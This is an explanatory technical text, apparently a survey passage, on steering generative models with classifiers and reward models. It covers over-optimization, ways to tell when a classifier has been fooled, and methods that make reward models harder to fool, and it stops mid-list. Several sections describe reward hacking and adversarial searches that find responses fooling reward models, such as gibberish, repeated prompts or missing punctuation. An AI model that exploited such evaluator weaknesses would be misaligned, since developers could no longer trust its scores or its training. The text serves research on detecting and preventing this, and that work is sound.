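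The developer would need fewer human ratings if the classifier ranked 10,000 reviews and people rated mainly those near the top. In this example, the top 100 would all be complaints, so a few dozen ratings would reveal the fault. Welbl and colleagues oversampled high-scoring texts in a similar way when they studied toxicity. The developer would still need some ratings from the rest of the ranking to find the best n.

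Khalaf and colleagues describe the calibration as a one-time step and suggest using as the judge either a language model or a better reward model that is too slow for everyday use. This saves money but finds only those of the classifier's errors that the judge doesn't share. The result applies only to the language model, classifier and kind of prompt in the sample. A developer who replaced the classifier would need to calibrate again, but could reuse the old ratings with the new scores if the language model and prompts stayed the same.

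### How the limit depends on training data

A reward model trained on more comparisons should tolerate stronger steering. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove a limit on the gain in a simplified model where the quality of responses follows a bell curve:

gain ≤ σ · √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

K is the maximum KL divergence allowed for steering, M is the number of comparisons in the training data, σ is the standard deviation of quality, and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and in this model they give no information about any others. Once K exceeds the logarithm, stronger steering can't raise the limit. Ten times as much data therefore allows at most about 2.3 more nats of useful KL divergence.

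In their experiments, a 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied up to 300,000 comparisons to train smaller ones. They measured how the peak quality of best-of-n depended on M. In the main test, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80.3% for √M. But log M did nearly as well, at 99.0%, so this test is stronger evidence for slow growth than for the exact formula.

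The limit can't replace HedgeTune because p is hard to measure for a real classifier, and because the limit caps the gain but doesn't predict when quality will start to fall.

### When the sampler is at fault

Best-of-n scores finished texts, so if its output gets worse as n grows, the score must be the cause. Methods that steer during generation also have to estimate how an unfinished text or image will turn out. A poor estimate can cause over-optimization even when the score is perfect.

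In *Are we really tilting?*, Dandapanthula and Boffi (2026) prove this for flow and diffusion models, which turn random noise into an image in many small steps. To reach the target p(x) · exp(λ · r(x)), the program needs, at every step, the average of exp(λ · r) over all the images that could still result. It can't compute this average exactly, so it usually estimates it from a few possible images, sometimes just one.

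They work out a case where the original outputs follow a bell curve with variance σ² and the reward is −(x − a)², which is highest at a. The reward contains no error, because a really is the best point. The table shows the result at λσ² = 1.

| | Exact target | Guidance from one possible output |
|---|---|---|
| How far the average moves towards a | 67% of the way | 108% of the way |
| Variance left | 33% | 14% |

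The crude estimate pushes the average past the best point and removes too much variance. At λσ² = 3, the exact target would keep 14% of the variance, but the crude version keeps only 0.25%. Using more possible outputs per step helps slowly, because with k of them the result can differ from the one-output result by at most an amount that grows like √(log k).

Dandapanthula and Boffi propose weakening the guidance while the outcome is still uncertain:

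λₜ = λ / (1 + 2λvₜ)

Here vₜ is the variance of the finished output given the current state. It shrinks to zero at the end, when the guidance reaches full strength. The correction is exact if the original outputs follow a bell curve with the same variance in every direction. In their tests on the image generator FLUX.1, it worked at least as well as using eight possible outputs per step, with an eighth of the computation. When they rewarded blue in a picture of a fox, ordinary guidance washed out the orange fur, while the corrected version turned the sweater and background blue and kept the fox orange. These pictures are hand-picked, so they show only what the correction can do.

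Guidance can also fail to favour the better of two very different kinds of output. Suppose the two kinds are equally common and the reward penalises one by a fixed amount. The reward is flat within each kind, so its gradient is zero and guidance leaves the split at 50–50, however large the penalty. Running the process four times and keeping the output with the highest reward raises the share of the better kind to 94%.

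Steering can fail because of errors in the classifier or the sampler, and improving one doesn't correct errors in the other. The average score sometimes shows which is responsible. Under the exact target, the average score never falls as λ rises, because its rate of change equals the variance of the score, which can't be negative. If the measured average does fall, the sampler isn't reaching the target. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* describes this pattern in earlier text-steering methods, which produced degenerate text with lower rewards when the strength was too high. If the score rises while quality falls, either the classifier or the sampler could be responsible.

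The proofs don't cover text, and all the realistic tests used images. But text methods rely on similar estimates. FUDGE and ARGS score a text from its first words, and EntRGi scores blends of words, so their samplers could plausibly cause the same kind of failure.

### Whether a KL penalty is enough

PPLM and most reinforcement learning with reward models rely on a KL penalty. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (Liang, Zhang and Yang, 2026) reports that such a penalty only delayed reward hacking in image generators. A model rewarded for drawing the requested objects began to leave out backgrounds and repeat the same structures. The penalty slowed the rise in reward, but models trained with and without it produced pictures with similar faults once they reached similar rewards. The paper gives no measurements for this observation.

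Gao and colleagues measured the effect of the penalty for text. At any given KL divergence, models trained with different penalties had the same true quality, so the penalty acted like stopping training earlier. It also raised the small reward model's score at a given KL divergence, which widened the gap between score and quality. They caution that the result may depend heavily on the training settings.

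Other evidence shows that staying close to the original model protects fluency. Bing and Shao's distance penalty had this effect, although it wasn't a KL penalty. Zhang and colleagues found their high-scoring gibberish by searching without a KL penalty. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* limited the reward each token could receive, which keeps the output close to the original model. With a tight enough limit, ARGS no longer showed reward hacking, even at higher strengths.

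These findings are compatible because KL divergence measures how unusual the output is for the original model, not how bad it is. If 30% of a model's reviews are positive, making all of them positive requires a divergence of at least log(1/0.3), or 1.2 nats. If 2% mention an anniversary, making all of them do so requires at least 3.9 nats. Writing only the gibberish about soup would require 13.8 nats. A limit of 5 nats therefore rules out a model that writes only gibberish but allows one that mentions an anniversary in every review. Pictures without backgrounds may also be common enough for an image generator to produce them with little divergence.

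A tight KL limit may make models rely more on simple features. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied language models trained directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. The models' quality followed the same formula that Gao and colleagues had found for reinforcement learning. Models with a smaller KL budget relied more on simple features such as length. Correcting for length during training didn't prevent over-optimization and may have made it worse.

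## How to tell that the classifier has been fooled

Most developers have few or none of the true-quality scores that HedgeTune needs, so they rely on easier checks, such as a second classifier or a measure of fluency. Each check detects only some errors, so a good result on one check can be misleading.

### Reading one table of results

Kumar and colleagues tested MuCoLa in 2022 with an unusually full set of checks. They steered GPT-2 Large towards positive sentiment from 15 openings and generated 20 continuations of each, all 20 tokens long. They then measured sentiment with three classifiers that took no part in the steering, one trained on SST-2 film reviews, one on Yelp reviews, and one on 15 sentiment datasets. They measured perplexity with GPT-2 XL and grammar with a classifier trained on CoLA, a collection of acceptable and unacceptable sentences. The last column gives the number of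 different words divided by the total number of words.

| Method | Positive, SST-2 evaluator | Positive, Yelp evaluator | Positive, 15-dataset evaluator | Perplexity | Grammatical | Distinct words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered GPT-2 | 46.7% | 47.7% | 61.3% | 38.6 | 78.7% | 0.64 |
| FUDGE | 67.6% | 63.0% | 79.3% | 10.3 | 94.0% | 0.51 |
| GeDi | 99.0% | 96.3% | 99.7% | 268.7 | 54.0% | 0.69 |
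| DExperts | 91.2% | 83.4% | 95.4% | 55.4 | 81.6% | 0.61 |
| MuCoLa | 93.7% | 91.0% | 96.0% | 28.9 | 76.7% | 0.53 |

The scoring models that guided FUDGE, GeDi and DExperts were trained on SST-2. This version of MuCoLa used two guiding classifiers, one trained on SST-2 and one on Yelp.

GeDi gets clearly the best sentiment scores from all three held-out classifiers. But its perplexity is seven times that of unsteered text, and the grammar classifier accepts only 54% of GeDi's output. The sentiment classifiers did not detect these problems because they scored only sentiment. Adding more sentiment classifiers would probably not have helped.

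The results also don't establish that GeDi's texts are positive. Many of them are probably unlike the three classifiers' training data, and Gupta and colleagues showed that a sentiment classifier can give scrambled reviews almost the same scores as readable ones. Human raters could have settled the question, but Kumar and colleagues asked them to compare only MuCoLa and DExperts. In one of the published samples, GeDi continued "Once upon a time" with "unseen world through vivid mystical experience! One enjoys becoming connected with the unseen." Most readers would probably call this both positive and badly written. So a text can be badly written and still have the attribute, though we can't tell from one sample how often that happened.

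### Perplexity, grammar and repetition

Very low perplexity can also be a bad sign, so Kumar and colleagues ranked methods by how close their perplexity was to the 38.6 of unsteered text. They mention repetition and the use of only common words as possible causes of very low values such as FUDGE's 10.3. FUDGE's texts have fewer distinct words than unsteered ones, but so do MuCoLa's, whose perplexity is nearly three times FUDGE's. A longer FUDGE sample is a plain, readable story about two men in a diner. Common words may therefore explain FUDGE's low perplexity better than repetition.

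An average can also hide bad text. If half the tokens in a text belong to a repetitive loop with a perplexity of 5 and the other half are gibberish with a perplexity of 298, the whole text has a perplexity of 38.6, the same as the unsteered value. A few terrible texts can also raise the average over many texts when most of them are fine. If 5% of the texts had a perplexity of 5,000 and the rest 20, the average would be 269, almost the same as GeDi's. This is unlikely to explain GeDi's result, since its share of grammatically acceptable texts fell by 25 percentage points. A developer can check by plotting the perplexities of individual texts and reading the extreme ones.

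Perplexity also depends on length. For unsteered GPT-2 it was 54.9 at 12 tokens, 38.6 at 20 and 36.3 at 50, so a comparison is fair only between texts of equal length. Even then, readers may not notice a large difference in perplexity. DExperts had nearly twice the perplexity of most versions of MuCoLa, but annotators rated the two equally fluent in 82% of their judgements and preferred DExperts slightly more often in the rest.

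The grammar classifier rejected about a fifth of even GPT-2's ordinary output, perhaps partly because the texts stop in mid-sentence, and almost a third at 12 tokens. It can also accept text that is grammatical but tediously repetitive, such as a 50-token MuCoLa sample containing "the people were the most kind, the people were the most just".

The share of distinct words detects this kind of repetition, but it is higher for GeDi's text than for unsteered text, because a jumble of words seldom repeats itself. Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026), in *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, found that a similar measure, the type-token ratio, tracked fluency better than perplexity did. They tested prompting, fine-tuning and methods that alter a model's internal activations. Their finding may not apply to a method that fails like GeDi, because their activation-steered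 texts lost fluency at least partly through repetition, which the ratio is good at detecting.

None of these measures would flag a readable complaint about an anniversary dinner, but a developer can detect the pattern by comparing how often each word or format appears in steered and unsteered texts. In the earlier example with λ = 10, mentions of anniversaries rose from 2% to 57% of reviews, which would be noticeable in a sample of 100. The share of distinct words might hardly change, since each review could use "anniversary" only once.

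### What a held-out classifier corrects

A held-out classifier reveals errors that only the guiding classifier makes. In the earlier example of the winner's curse, best-of-16 chose a text with an average score of 2.5 and an average quality of 1.25. Now suppose that half the variance of the guiding classifier's error comes from mistakes that the held-out classifier shares. The held-out classifier's own mistakes average out to zero because the selection didn't use them, but the shared ones don't. It therefore gives the chosen text an average score of 1.25 + 0.625 = 1.875, which is still half of the original overestimate above the true quality.

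Training on similar data is one reason a guide and an evaluator can make the same mistakes. Kumar and colleagues trained two guides for each method, one on SST-2 and one on Yelp, and the results depended on the evaluator. The MuCoLa row here is for a version with a single guiding classifier.

| Method | SST-2 guide, SST-2 evaluator | SST-2 guide, Yelp evaluator | Yelp guide, SST-2 evaluator | Yelp guide, Yelp evaluator |
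|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeDi | 99.0% | 96.3% | 84.0% | 95.7% |
| DExperts | 91.2% | 83.4% | 81.1% | 85.8% |
| MuCoLa | 84.6% | 77.5% | 83.0% | 83.6% |
| FUDGE | 67.6% | 63.0% | 71.0% | 70.0% |

For DExperts, the SST-2 guide scores 10 points higher than the Yelp guide on the SST-2 evaluator but 2 points lower on the Yelp evaluator. Kumar and colleagues report this pattern for all methods, but FUDGE is a partial exception. Its Yelp guide scored higher on both evaluators, though by 7.0 points on the Yelp evaluator and only 3.4 on the SST-2 evaluator.

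Shared mistakes are one possible explanation. Another is that a guide trained on film reviews produces the kind of praise found in film reviews, and an evaluator trained on the same data recognises it more reliably. The results don't distinguish between these explanations. In either case, a developer who picks an evaluator trained on the same data as the guide will probably overestimate how well the steering worked.

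*A Comparative Study of Controlled Text Generation Systems Using Level-Playing-Field Evaluation Principles* (2026) warns that the choice of evaluator can change the ranking of sentiment-control systems, especially if the evaluator was trained on a single dataset. It averages the scores of three classifiers to reduce this bias, but the average hides disagreement between them. For example, GeDi with the Yelp guide scored 84.0%, 95.7% and 91.0% on the three evaluators, which would average to 90.2%.

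#### Default labels for nonsense

A held-out classifier can also match the request by accident, as Bing and Shao found in one test. They asked for reviews with four attributes: negative, male, American cuisine and present tense. The system produced incoherent text with a perplexity of about 1,181, compared with 43 when they took the concept code from a real review. The held-out classifiers still assigned the requested labels 64% of the time on average, against 42.5% for guessing. On degraded text, they tended to output "negative", "male" and "present" whatever the request, which happened to match three of the four requested attributes.

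The results for each attribute exposed the problem, since gender was correct in 100% of the texts while cuisine was below chance. On 39 other combinations of attributes, the same system scored 41%. A similar test for sentiment would steer once towards positive text and once towards negative text. If the held-out classifier labels all nonsense as positive, steering will seem very successful towards positive text and completely unsuccessful towards negative text.

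### Shared blind spots and disagreement

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained five versions of the language model T5 from scratch, changing only the random seed, and fine-tuned each one five times on the same preference data. At the largest model size, the 25 reward models had an average accuracy of 71.4% on Reddit summaries, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points. But two reward models from different pretraining runs disagreed on the best of 16 summaries more than half the time.

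Reward models from the same pretraining run as the guide gave higher scores to the texts it rated highest than reward models from other runs did. A held-out classifier is therefore a weaker check if it is built on the same language model as the guide, even if it was fine-tuned separately. Shared preference data had a similar effect. When Eisenstein and colleagues used reinforcement learning, an evaluator trained on the same preferences as the guide detected less reward hacking than PaLM 2, a language model prompted to pick the better response.

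The reward models also agreed less and less about how to rank texts as reinforcement learning went on, particularly when the KL penalty was weak. Growing disagreement is therefore a useful warning sign. A developer can score the steered texts with several classifiers, check whether the classifiers' scores differ more than they do for unsteered texts, and read the texts on which the classifiers disagree most.

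Low disagreement is much less informative. Eisenstein and colleagues describe five kinds of reward hacking that their ensembles (groups of reward models) didn't prevent. For example, about 8% of the responses in the preference data contained lists, and lists were no more common in preferred responses than in rejected ones. After reinforcement learning, about half the responses contained lists, with the ensemble and with three of its five members used alone. Summaries optimized for quality became twice as long. They suggest that disagreement within an ensemble reflects uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad texts, but that far from the training data the members can all extrapolate in the same wrong way.

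#### Why agreement can't prove a score right

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give a short proof that more classifiers can't solve this problem by themselves. In simplified form, the score from classifier j is

scoreⱼ = quality + c + uⱼ

where c is an error common to all classifiers and uⱼ is the classifier's own error. The differences between classifiers depend only on the uⱼ terms. Now suppose the true quality is lower by some amount h and the common error is higher by h. Every score stays exactly the same, so nothing computed from the scores can distinguish the two cases. If three classifiers all give a review 0.9, it may be a good review or a complaint with a cue that all three overrate. Only outside evidence, such as a human rating, can show which.

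Correlated errors also reduce how much each extra classifier adds. If n classifiers make errors with an average correlation of ρ, they are worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1) · ρ)

independent ones. In one test by Afrin and Shihab, four reward models were worth about 1.5 by this kind of measure.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found the same problem in much larger models. Nine language models from seven families labelled sentence pairs from MNLI as entailment, contradiction or neutral. The correlation of their errors was 0.39, so they were worth only 2.2 independent judges, and no number of similar judges would be worth more than 2.6. All nine agreed on 319 of 1,000 items, and 29 of those verdicts differed from the majority of 100 human annotators. Some of the 29 may not be clear mistakes, because the dataset included many items on which people disagree. The correlation could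 also be different for judgments of sentiment or fluency.

A model can even learn to exploit errors that several evaluators share. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a language model on the combined judgement of several evaluators. Accuracy on school maths problems rose and then fell, while the combined reward kept rising.

Outside evidence has errors too. Afrin and Shihab compared the scores of two held-out judges from different model families and found a correlation of 0.42 on maths problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where the judges tended to favour opposite responses. A developer using only one of the judges would not have discovered the disagreement.

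### Editing a single text

Scores for whole collections can't show why a particular text scored high. The simplest way to find out is to change the text and score it again. Suppose a classifier gives 0.75 to "We came for our anniversary and waited an hour for cold soup." If "for our anniversary" is replaced with "on a Tuesday", the complaint is just as clear. If the score drops to 0.10, the classifier was relying on the phrase "for our anniversary".

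Deleting words one at a time, with one classifier run per word, can reveal suspicious words that nobody thought to check. But deletion often breaks the sentence, and the new score may reflect the broken grammar instead of the missing word. Replacing the word avoids this problem if the new word fits. UNMASK uses a language model to make such rewrites automatically.

A small drop in the score doesn't prove that a word is harmless. In "superb soup, superb wine, superb staff", removing one "superb" may hardly change it because two remain. Testing every pair of words in a 20-word text would find more of these cases, but it takes 190 runs. A developer can instead replace all uses of a suspicious word at once.

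To test whether a classifier gives high scores to unreadable text, one can shuffle the words of a readable, high-scoring text and score it again, as Gupta and colleagues did. If the score barely changes, the classifier has a weakness, but the steered model may not have exploited it. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) builds on the same general idea. Afrin and Shihab describe using controlled changes to separate gains in content from gains that come from exploitable features.

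### Language models as judges

Researchers now often ask a large language model to rate steered text for the attribute and fluency. Such a judge can read a whole text and apply written instructions, which perplexity and word counts can't do. Macocco and colleagues compared the ratings of one judge, the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2, with their own ratings of 1,200 texts on a scale from 0 to 2. Agreement, measured by kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect), was 0.78 for whether the text expressed the wanted concept, 0.62 for fluency and 0.46 for whether it followed the instructions.

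Fluency was also the harder judgement in *Steering Without Breaking* (2026), which compared Claude Sonnet 4.6 with human raters on 100 texts.

| Property | Agreement with the human consensus |
|---|---|
| Sentiment | 99% |
| Topic | 97% |
| Formality | 89% |
| Fluency | 73% |

Agreement was only 55% on texts with a middling fluency score, so the judge is better at recognising very good and very bad writing than at detecting a gradual decline. Agreement was also 55% on informal texts, compared with 99% on formal ones. A developer steering towards informality would have less reason to trust the judge than the overall agreement of 89% suggests.

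People also disagree about fluency, which is part of the problem. The two human raters in the same comparison gave the same fluency rating to 66% of the texts. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) cites an earlier test of similar judges, in which the correlation was 0.58 between the judge and people and 0.57 between one person and another. This suggests that the judge was about as good as a single human rater, but the test used only five raters with 30 texts each.

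The wording of a judge's instructions can change which method wins. *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026) asked a judge to choose between two steering methods on 50 items and worded the question in three ways. One method won 40%, 48% or 66% of the time, depending on the wording. In a larger comparison, judges from two model families agreed on only 59.2% of items, or 73% when ties were left out.

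Asking a judge model the same question repeatedly doesn't reveal a fixed bias, because a biased judge would also answer consistently. *Breaking Bad Tokens* (2025) had GPT-4o mini rate the fluency of 250 texts three times and found the ratings substantially consistent, but this doesn't rule out such a bias. *MetaSteer* (2026) raises the further concern that steering studies often use the same language model to write texts and to judge them. When it compared model ratings with human ratings, agreement was about 0.70, but the comparison used only one annotator and 50 texts.

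### What human ratings can settle

Only people can show whether the output has the attribute as people understand it. In Welbl and colleagues' study of toxicity, annotators judged most of the texts that still scored as highly toxic to be harmless. A modest sample can expose a large error. If a classifier labels 95% of texts positive but people judge only 80 of 100 sampled texts positive, the standard error of the human estimate is 4 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the 15-point gap.

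Detecting small differences between methods takes far more ratings. In Kumar and colleagues' sentiment test, annotators judged MuCoLa's text alone to be positive in 23.3% of comparisons and DExperts' text alone in 16.7%. With 30 pairs of texts and three ratings per pair, that is 21 judgements against 15, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Raters can miss problems too. *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (2021) found that untrained raters couldn't distinguish GPT-3's writing from human writing and gave inconsistent reasons for their decisions. Judging whether a review is positive is easier than judging who wrote it, but the developer should still ask about the attribute, fluency and relevance separately, because a single overall rating wouldn't distinguish a broken text from a fluent complaint. Raters also shouldn't see the classifier's score or know which method produced the text.

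### The order of checks

It makes sense to start with the cheap checks and to test whether the text is readable before asking whether it has the attribute.

1. Generate unsteered and steered texts of the same length from the same prompts, at several steering strengths, and run every later check on both.
2. Compare perplexity, grammar and distinct words, and read the texts with extreme values.
3. Score the texts with held-out classifiers that have different training data and, if possible, different base models. Look at each classifier's results separately, and steer towards the opposite attribute as well.
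4. Find the texts on which the classifiers disagree, and the words and formats that steering has made much more common.
5. Replace the suspicious words in high-scoring texts and score the texts again.
6. Have people rate a random sample, plus extra texts with high scores or strong disagreement. A language model can rate a larger sample if its ratings match theirs.

The two failures usually produce different patterns of results.

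| Check | Unreadable text | Fluent text with a spurious feature |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | Far above normal for a jumble, far below for repetition | About normal |
| Grammar classifier | Often lower, but repetition may pass | About normal |
| Distinct words | Normal or high for a jumble, low for repetition | About normal, though one word or format appears in many more texts |
| Held-out classifiers | May stay high or fall back on a default label | Lower if they don't share the cue, high if they do |
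| Disagreement | May rise, but can stay low | Low if all the classifiers learned the cue |
| Edits | Shuffling the words hardly changes the score | Replacing the cue lowers the score, although the meaning relevant to the attribute is the same |
| Human ratings | Low fluency, with or without the attribute | Good fluency, but the attribute is often missing |

Successful steering can look much like the second failure until people rate the text. When steering works, words such as "delicious" should become more common in positive restaurant reviews, and removing them should lower the score. A spurious feature can also appear in reviews that really are positive. People will then rate the sentiment as positive, and the only sign of trouble may be that the feature appears far too often, for example if far too many reviews mention an anniversary.

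## Making the guiding classifier harder to fool

A developer whose guiding classifier has known faults can steer less strongly or try to repair the classifier. Researchers have tried changing its training data, its design and the number of classifiers used together. Many measured the improvement only on a fixed set of test texts, which may not show whether the classifier steers better.

Suppose again that 1% of a model's reviews are complaints that mention an anniversary and outscore everything else, and that retraining the classifier cuts this share to 0.1%. On a test set of 500 reviews, accuracy would rise by about 0.9 points, which is hard to distinguish from chance. Best-of-100 would return one of these complaints in 10% of runs instead of 63%, but best-of-1,000 would still do so in 63%. Making the error ten times rarer therefore allows ten times as many draws at the same failure rate,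 or about 2.3 more nats of KL divergence. Steering may also bring out another cue that the test set doesn't contain.

### Reversing the labels of edited reviews

A counterfactual example is a copy of a training text with a small edit that reverses its label. People can write such copies, but this is expensive. Wang and Culotta (2020), in *Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via Automatically Generated Counterfactuals*, automated the process for sentiment:

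1. Train an ordinary classifier and list the words to which it gives the most weight.
2. For each word, look for two sentences with opposite labels that are nearly identical apart from one word, such as "This was an amazing book" and "This was a boring book".
3. If the rest of the two sentences is similar enough, treat the word as a real cause of the label.
4. In every training text, replace such words with their antonyms and reverse the label.
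5. Train a new classifier on the original and edited texts together.

In reviews of Kindle books, the ordinary classifier learned to treat "free" as a negative word because it often appears in complaints such as "This was a free book that sounded boring to me". The edited copy of that review replaces "boring" with "interesting", so "free" now appears in a positive review.

The table shows accuracy on reviews that people had edited to reverse the sentiment.

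| Training data | Full film reviews | Sentences from film reviews | Sentences from Kindle reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original texts only | 61.5% | 60.5% | 51.4% |
| With automatic edits, words found by the program | 74.4% | 66.0% | 62.4% |
| With automatic edits, words chosen by annotators | 85.7% | 72.6% | 72.0% |
| With edits written by people | 86.9% | 76.2% | not tested |

The paper emphasises gains of 12 to 25 points, but these required annotators to choose 264 to 285 words per dataset. Without annotators, the gains were 5.5 to 13 points. Accuracy on unedited reviews also fell, in the worst case from 88.8% to 75.2%. Wang and Culotta attribute such losses to the spurious words, which still predict the label in those reviews.

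The method weakens a cue without removing it. In one example, the weight of "free" went from −1.41 to −0.92, so the word still cut the odds of a positive label by 60%, compared with 76% before. One reason may be that the program can't edit every text. If "anniversary" is three times as frequent in positive reviews as in negative ones, and the program adds an edited copy for a share s of all reviews, the ratio becomes

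(3 + s) / (1 + 3s)

At s = 1 the ratio is 1 and the cue is gone, but at s = 0.5 the ratio is still 1.4, and steering amplifies the remaining cue. With the odds-based target that DExperts uses and λ = 10, the share of reviews that mention an anniversary would rise from 2% to 39%. That is much better than the 99.9% without the edits, but a reader would still notice the increase.

Training on the edited texts also increased the weight of real sentiment words. The weight of "awesome" rose from 0.58 to 1.84, so adding the word multiplies the odds of a positive label by 6.3 instead of 1.8. This helps the classifier sort reviews that people wrote, but it also means that a steered model can raise its score more by adding "awesome" to a complaint. Wang and Culotta didn't test their classifiers under steering.

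### Switching off features inside the network

Replacing words works only if they have antonyms. Zhou and Zhu (2025), in *Fighting Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via a Causal Learning Perspective*, make the changes inside the network instead. Their Causally Calibrated Robust Classifier relies on an earlier finding that ordinary training produces good internal features for both the attribute and the cue, so only the last layer, which weighs these features, needs correcting.

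They first fine-tune BERT with a penalty on correlations between the features, so that each feature carries separate information. They then freeze everything except the last layer. For each training text, the program sets one feature at a time to zero and recalculates the prediction. If P is the probability of the correct label with the feature and P₀ the probability without it, the probability that the feature is both necessary and sufficient for the label is at least

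max(0, P − P₀)

The retraining favours weights that make this number large. In a complaint about an anniversary dinner, removing an "anniversary" feature would make the correct label more probable, so the feature would get no credit. (The paper prints the second term as the probability of a wrong label without the feature, probably a misprint, because that version would favour features that make no difference.)

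The method also gives extra weight to texts that the first classifier got wrong, since the cue is often misleading in these. If that classifier got 950 of 1,000 complaints right, each of the other 50 counts 19 times as much as each of the 950. Nobody has to mark which texts contain the cue. But a mislabeled text will often be counted as a mistake too, and it then gets the same extra weight.

Zhou and Zhu tested their method on fixed test sets from four datasets, including CivilComments and MNLI, and report that it did better than ordinary training and two other correction methods on most of them. The retraining changes only the weights of existing features, so nonsense that strongly activates the features for praise could still score high.

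### Showing a reward model what shouldn't matter

In preference data, the better answer often differs from the worse one in several ways. It may be more accurate but also longer and better formatted. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) describes Crome, a method meant to separate these differences by adding artificial pairs of answers to a reward model's training data.

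A large language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, lists the qualities that matter for a question, such as factual accuracy. It then rewrites an answer to improve or worsen one of them while changing as little else as possible. The reward model learns to prefer the better version.

To show the reward model what shouldn't matter, the program attaches a pair of answers to an unrelated question and labels them a tie. A long and a short answer about soup are equally useless to someone who asked about tax, so the reward model has no good reason to prefer the long one. If Δ is the difference between the two rewards, the loss for a tie is

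−½ · [ log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ) ]

The loss on a neutral pair is lowest, at 0.69, when the two rewards are equal, and rises to 2.02 when they differ by 4. This discourages a preference for length even if nobody suspected one. The method doesn't carry over directly to a sentiment classifier, because the classifier's input doesn't include a question. Paraphrases could serve as neutral pairs, but Srivastava and colleagues warn that a paraphrase can accidentally change the content.

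On RewardBench, a fixed test set, Crome raised accuracy from 81.2% to 87.8% with one 9-billion-parameter base model. RRM, an earlier method that adds comparisons with responses to other prompts, reached 82.5%. On a version of the benchmark with reworded or cluttered texts, Crome beat RRM on most of the 23 types of change. Even so, its accuracy there was about 20% lower than on the original benchmark, compared with 22% lower for RRM.

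Srivastava and colleagues also tested Crome with best-of-n, a mild form of steering. They used GPT-4 to compare the responses that Crome selected with those that an ordinary reward model selected.

| Draws (n) | Crome wins | Ordinary model wins | Ties | Crome's share without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 28.1% | 13.9% | 58.1% | 67% |
| 8 | 34.3% | 17.2% | 48.4% | 67% |
| 16 | 39.9% | 20.5% | 39.5% | 66% |
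| 32 | 44.8% | 21.9% | 33.3% | 67% |

Crome made the better choice about twice as often as the ordinary model. The paper presents the gains at larger n as evidence that Crome resists rare cues, but Crome's share of the decided comparisons stayed the same, and only the number of ties fell. Crome's lead did grow with n on a safety test. These results don't show how far anyone could push Crome's score before quality falls, because best-of-32 has a KL divergence of at most 2.5 nats and the table compares the two reward models without showing how good either model's choices were.

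### Training on texts that fooled the classifier

Crome depends on a language model's judgement of what matters in an answer. A search directed at the classifier itself can find faults that nobody thought to look for. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, built such a search, called Adv-RM. It needs the target reward model, r₁, and a second reward model, r₂:

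1. Train a language model by reinforcement learning to write responses with a high value of r₁(x) − λ · r₂(x), with λ between 8 and 12. Responses that r₁ rates below the average for ordinary responses get a penalty instead.
2. Keep the responses that r₁ rates above average and on which the two reward models disagree unusually strongly.
3. Pair each of these with an ordinary response to the same prompt, and label the ordinary one as better.
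4. Add about 1,000 such pairs to the original preference data and train a new reward model from scratch.
5. Repeat the search on the new reward model. After two rounds, the search no longer succeeded.

The large λ pushes the generator toward responses that r₂ scores low. With equal weights, it could produce good responses that r₁ merely scores higher than r₂ does. In a test with a gold reward model, equal weights cut the success rate from 93% to 16%.

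The search also worked on three leading reward models. Bukharin and colleagues counted a success when the reward model scored the generated response higher but people preferred the other one. The search succeeded in 100% of the pairs for a 27-billion-parameter Skywork model, and in 83% and 79% for two Nemotron models with 70 and 340 billion parameters. The Skywork model gave high rewards to responses that only repeated the prompt. The smaller Nemotron model could reward gibberish in the middle of a long text, and the larger one could reward responses without punctuation. When Llama 405B replaced people as the judge, it rated only 24% of the attacks on the 70-billion-parameter model as successful, so a language model can miss many such faults.

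#### How much longer optimization stayed useful

This study tested the repaired reward models by optimizing against them, which most research on robust classifiers does not do. With real preference data, a language model trained with an Adv-RM reward model stayed better than its starting point for two to three times as many steps as one trained the ordinary way. The process took 672 GPU-hours instead of 224, including the two rounds of attacks.

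In the test with a gold reward model, the extra steps raised peak quality only slightly, and the main benefit was that quality fell less afterwards. A developer who can find the right stopping point, for example with HedgeTune, would therefore gain little from Adv-RM. It is more useful to someone who has no true-quality scores and might stop too late. The benefit hardly showed in accuracy on RewardBench, which rose only from 83.3% to 84.0%.

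Adv-RM can't find an error that both reward models share, because r₂ must give the response a low score. Its labels can also be wrong, since no person checks whether the generated response is worse. In the test on the two Nemotron models, people didn't confirm this for about a fifth of the pairs. Adding many more than 1,000 examples made the results worse, perhaps because the examples were too similar. The attack failed after two rounds, but that shows only that this search no longer works. Zhang and colleagues found their high-scoring gibberish with a different search, which might still succeed.

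The study also helps show when disagreement between reward models is informative. Disagreement had a correlation of −0.05 with true quality on ordinary responses, but −0.70 on the responses that Adv-RM had generated. Penalising every disagreement during steering would therefore mostly add noise while the text is still ordinary.

#### Searching with the reward model's own guidance

Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, use word-by-word steering to find failures. Their method, REFORM, starts with a language model trained on reversed preferences, so that it writes bad responses. It then steers this model towards high rewards. At each step, the program considers the k most probable tokens and picks the token w with the highest value of

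r(hw) + α · log p⁻(w | h)

where h is the text so far, p⁻ is the probability under the badly behaved model, and α sets how much fluency counts. If the finished response is still bad but gets a high reward, the program has found a failure. The search for good responses with unfairly low rewards works the other way round, by steering a well-behaved model towards low rewards.

The full procedure has four steps:

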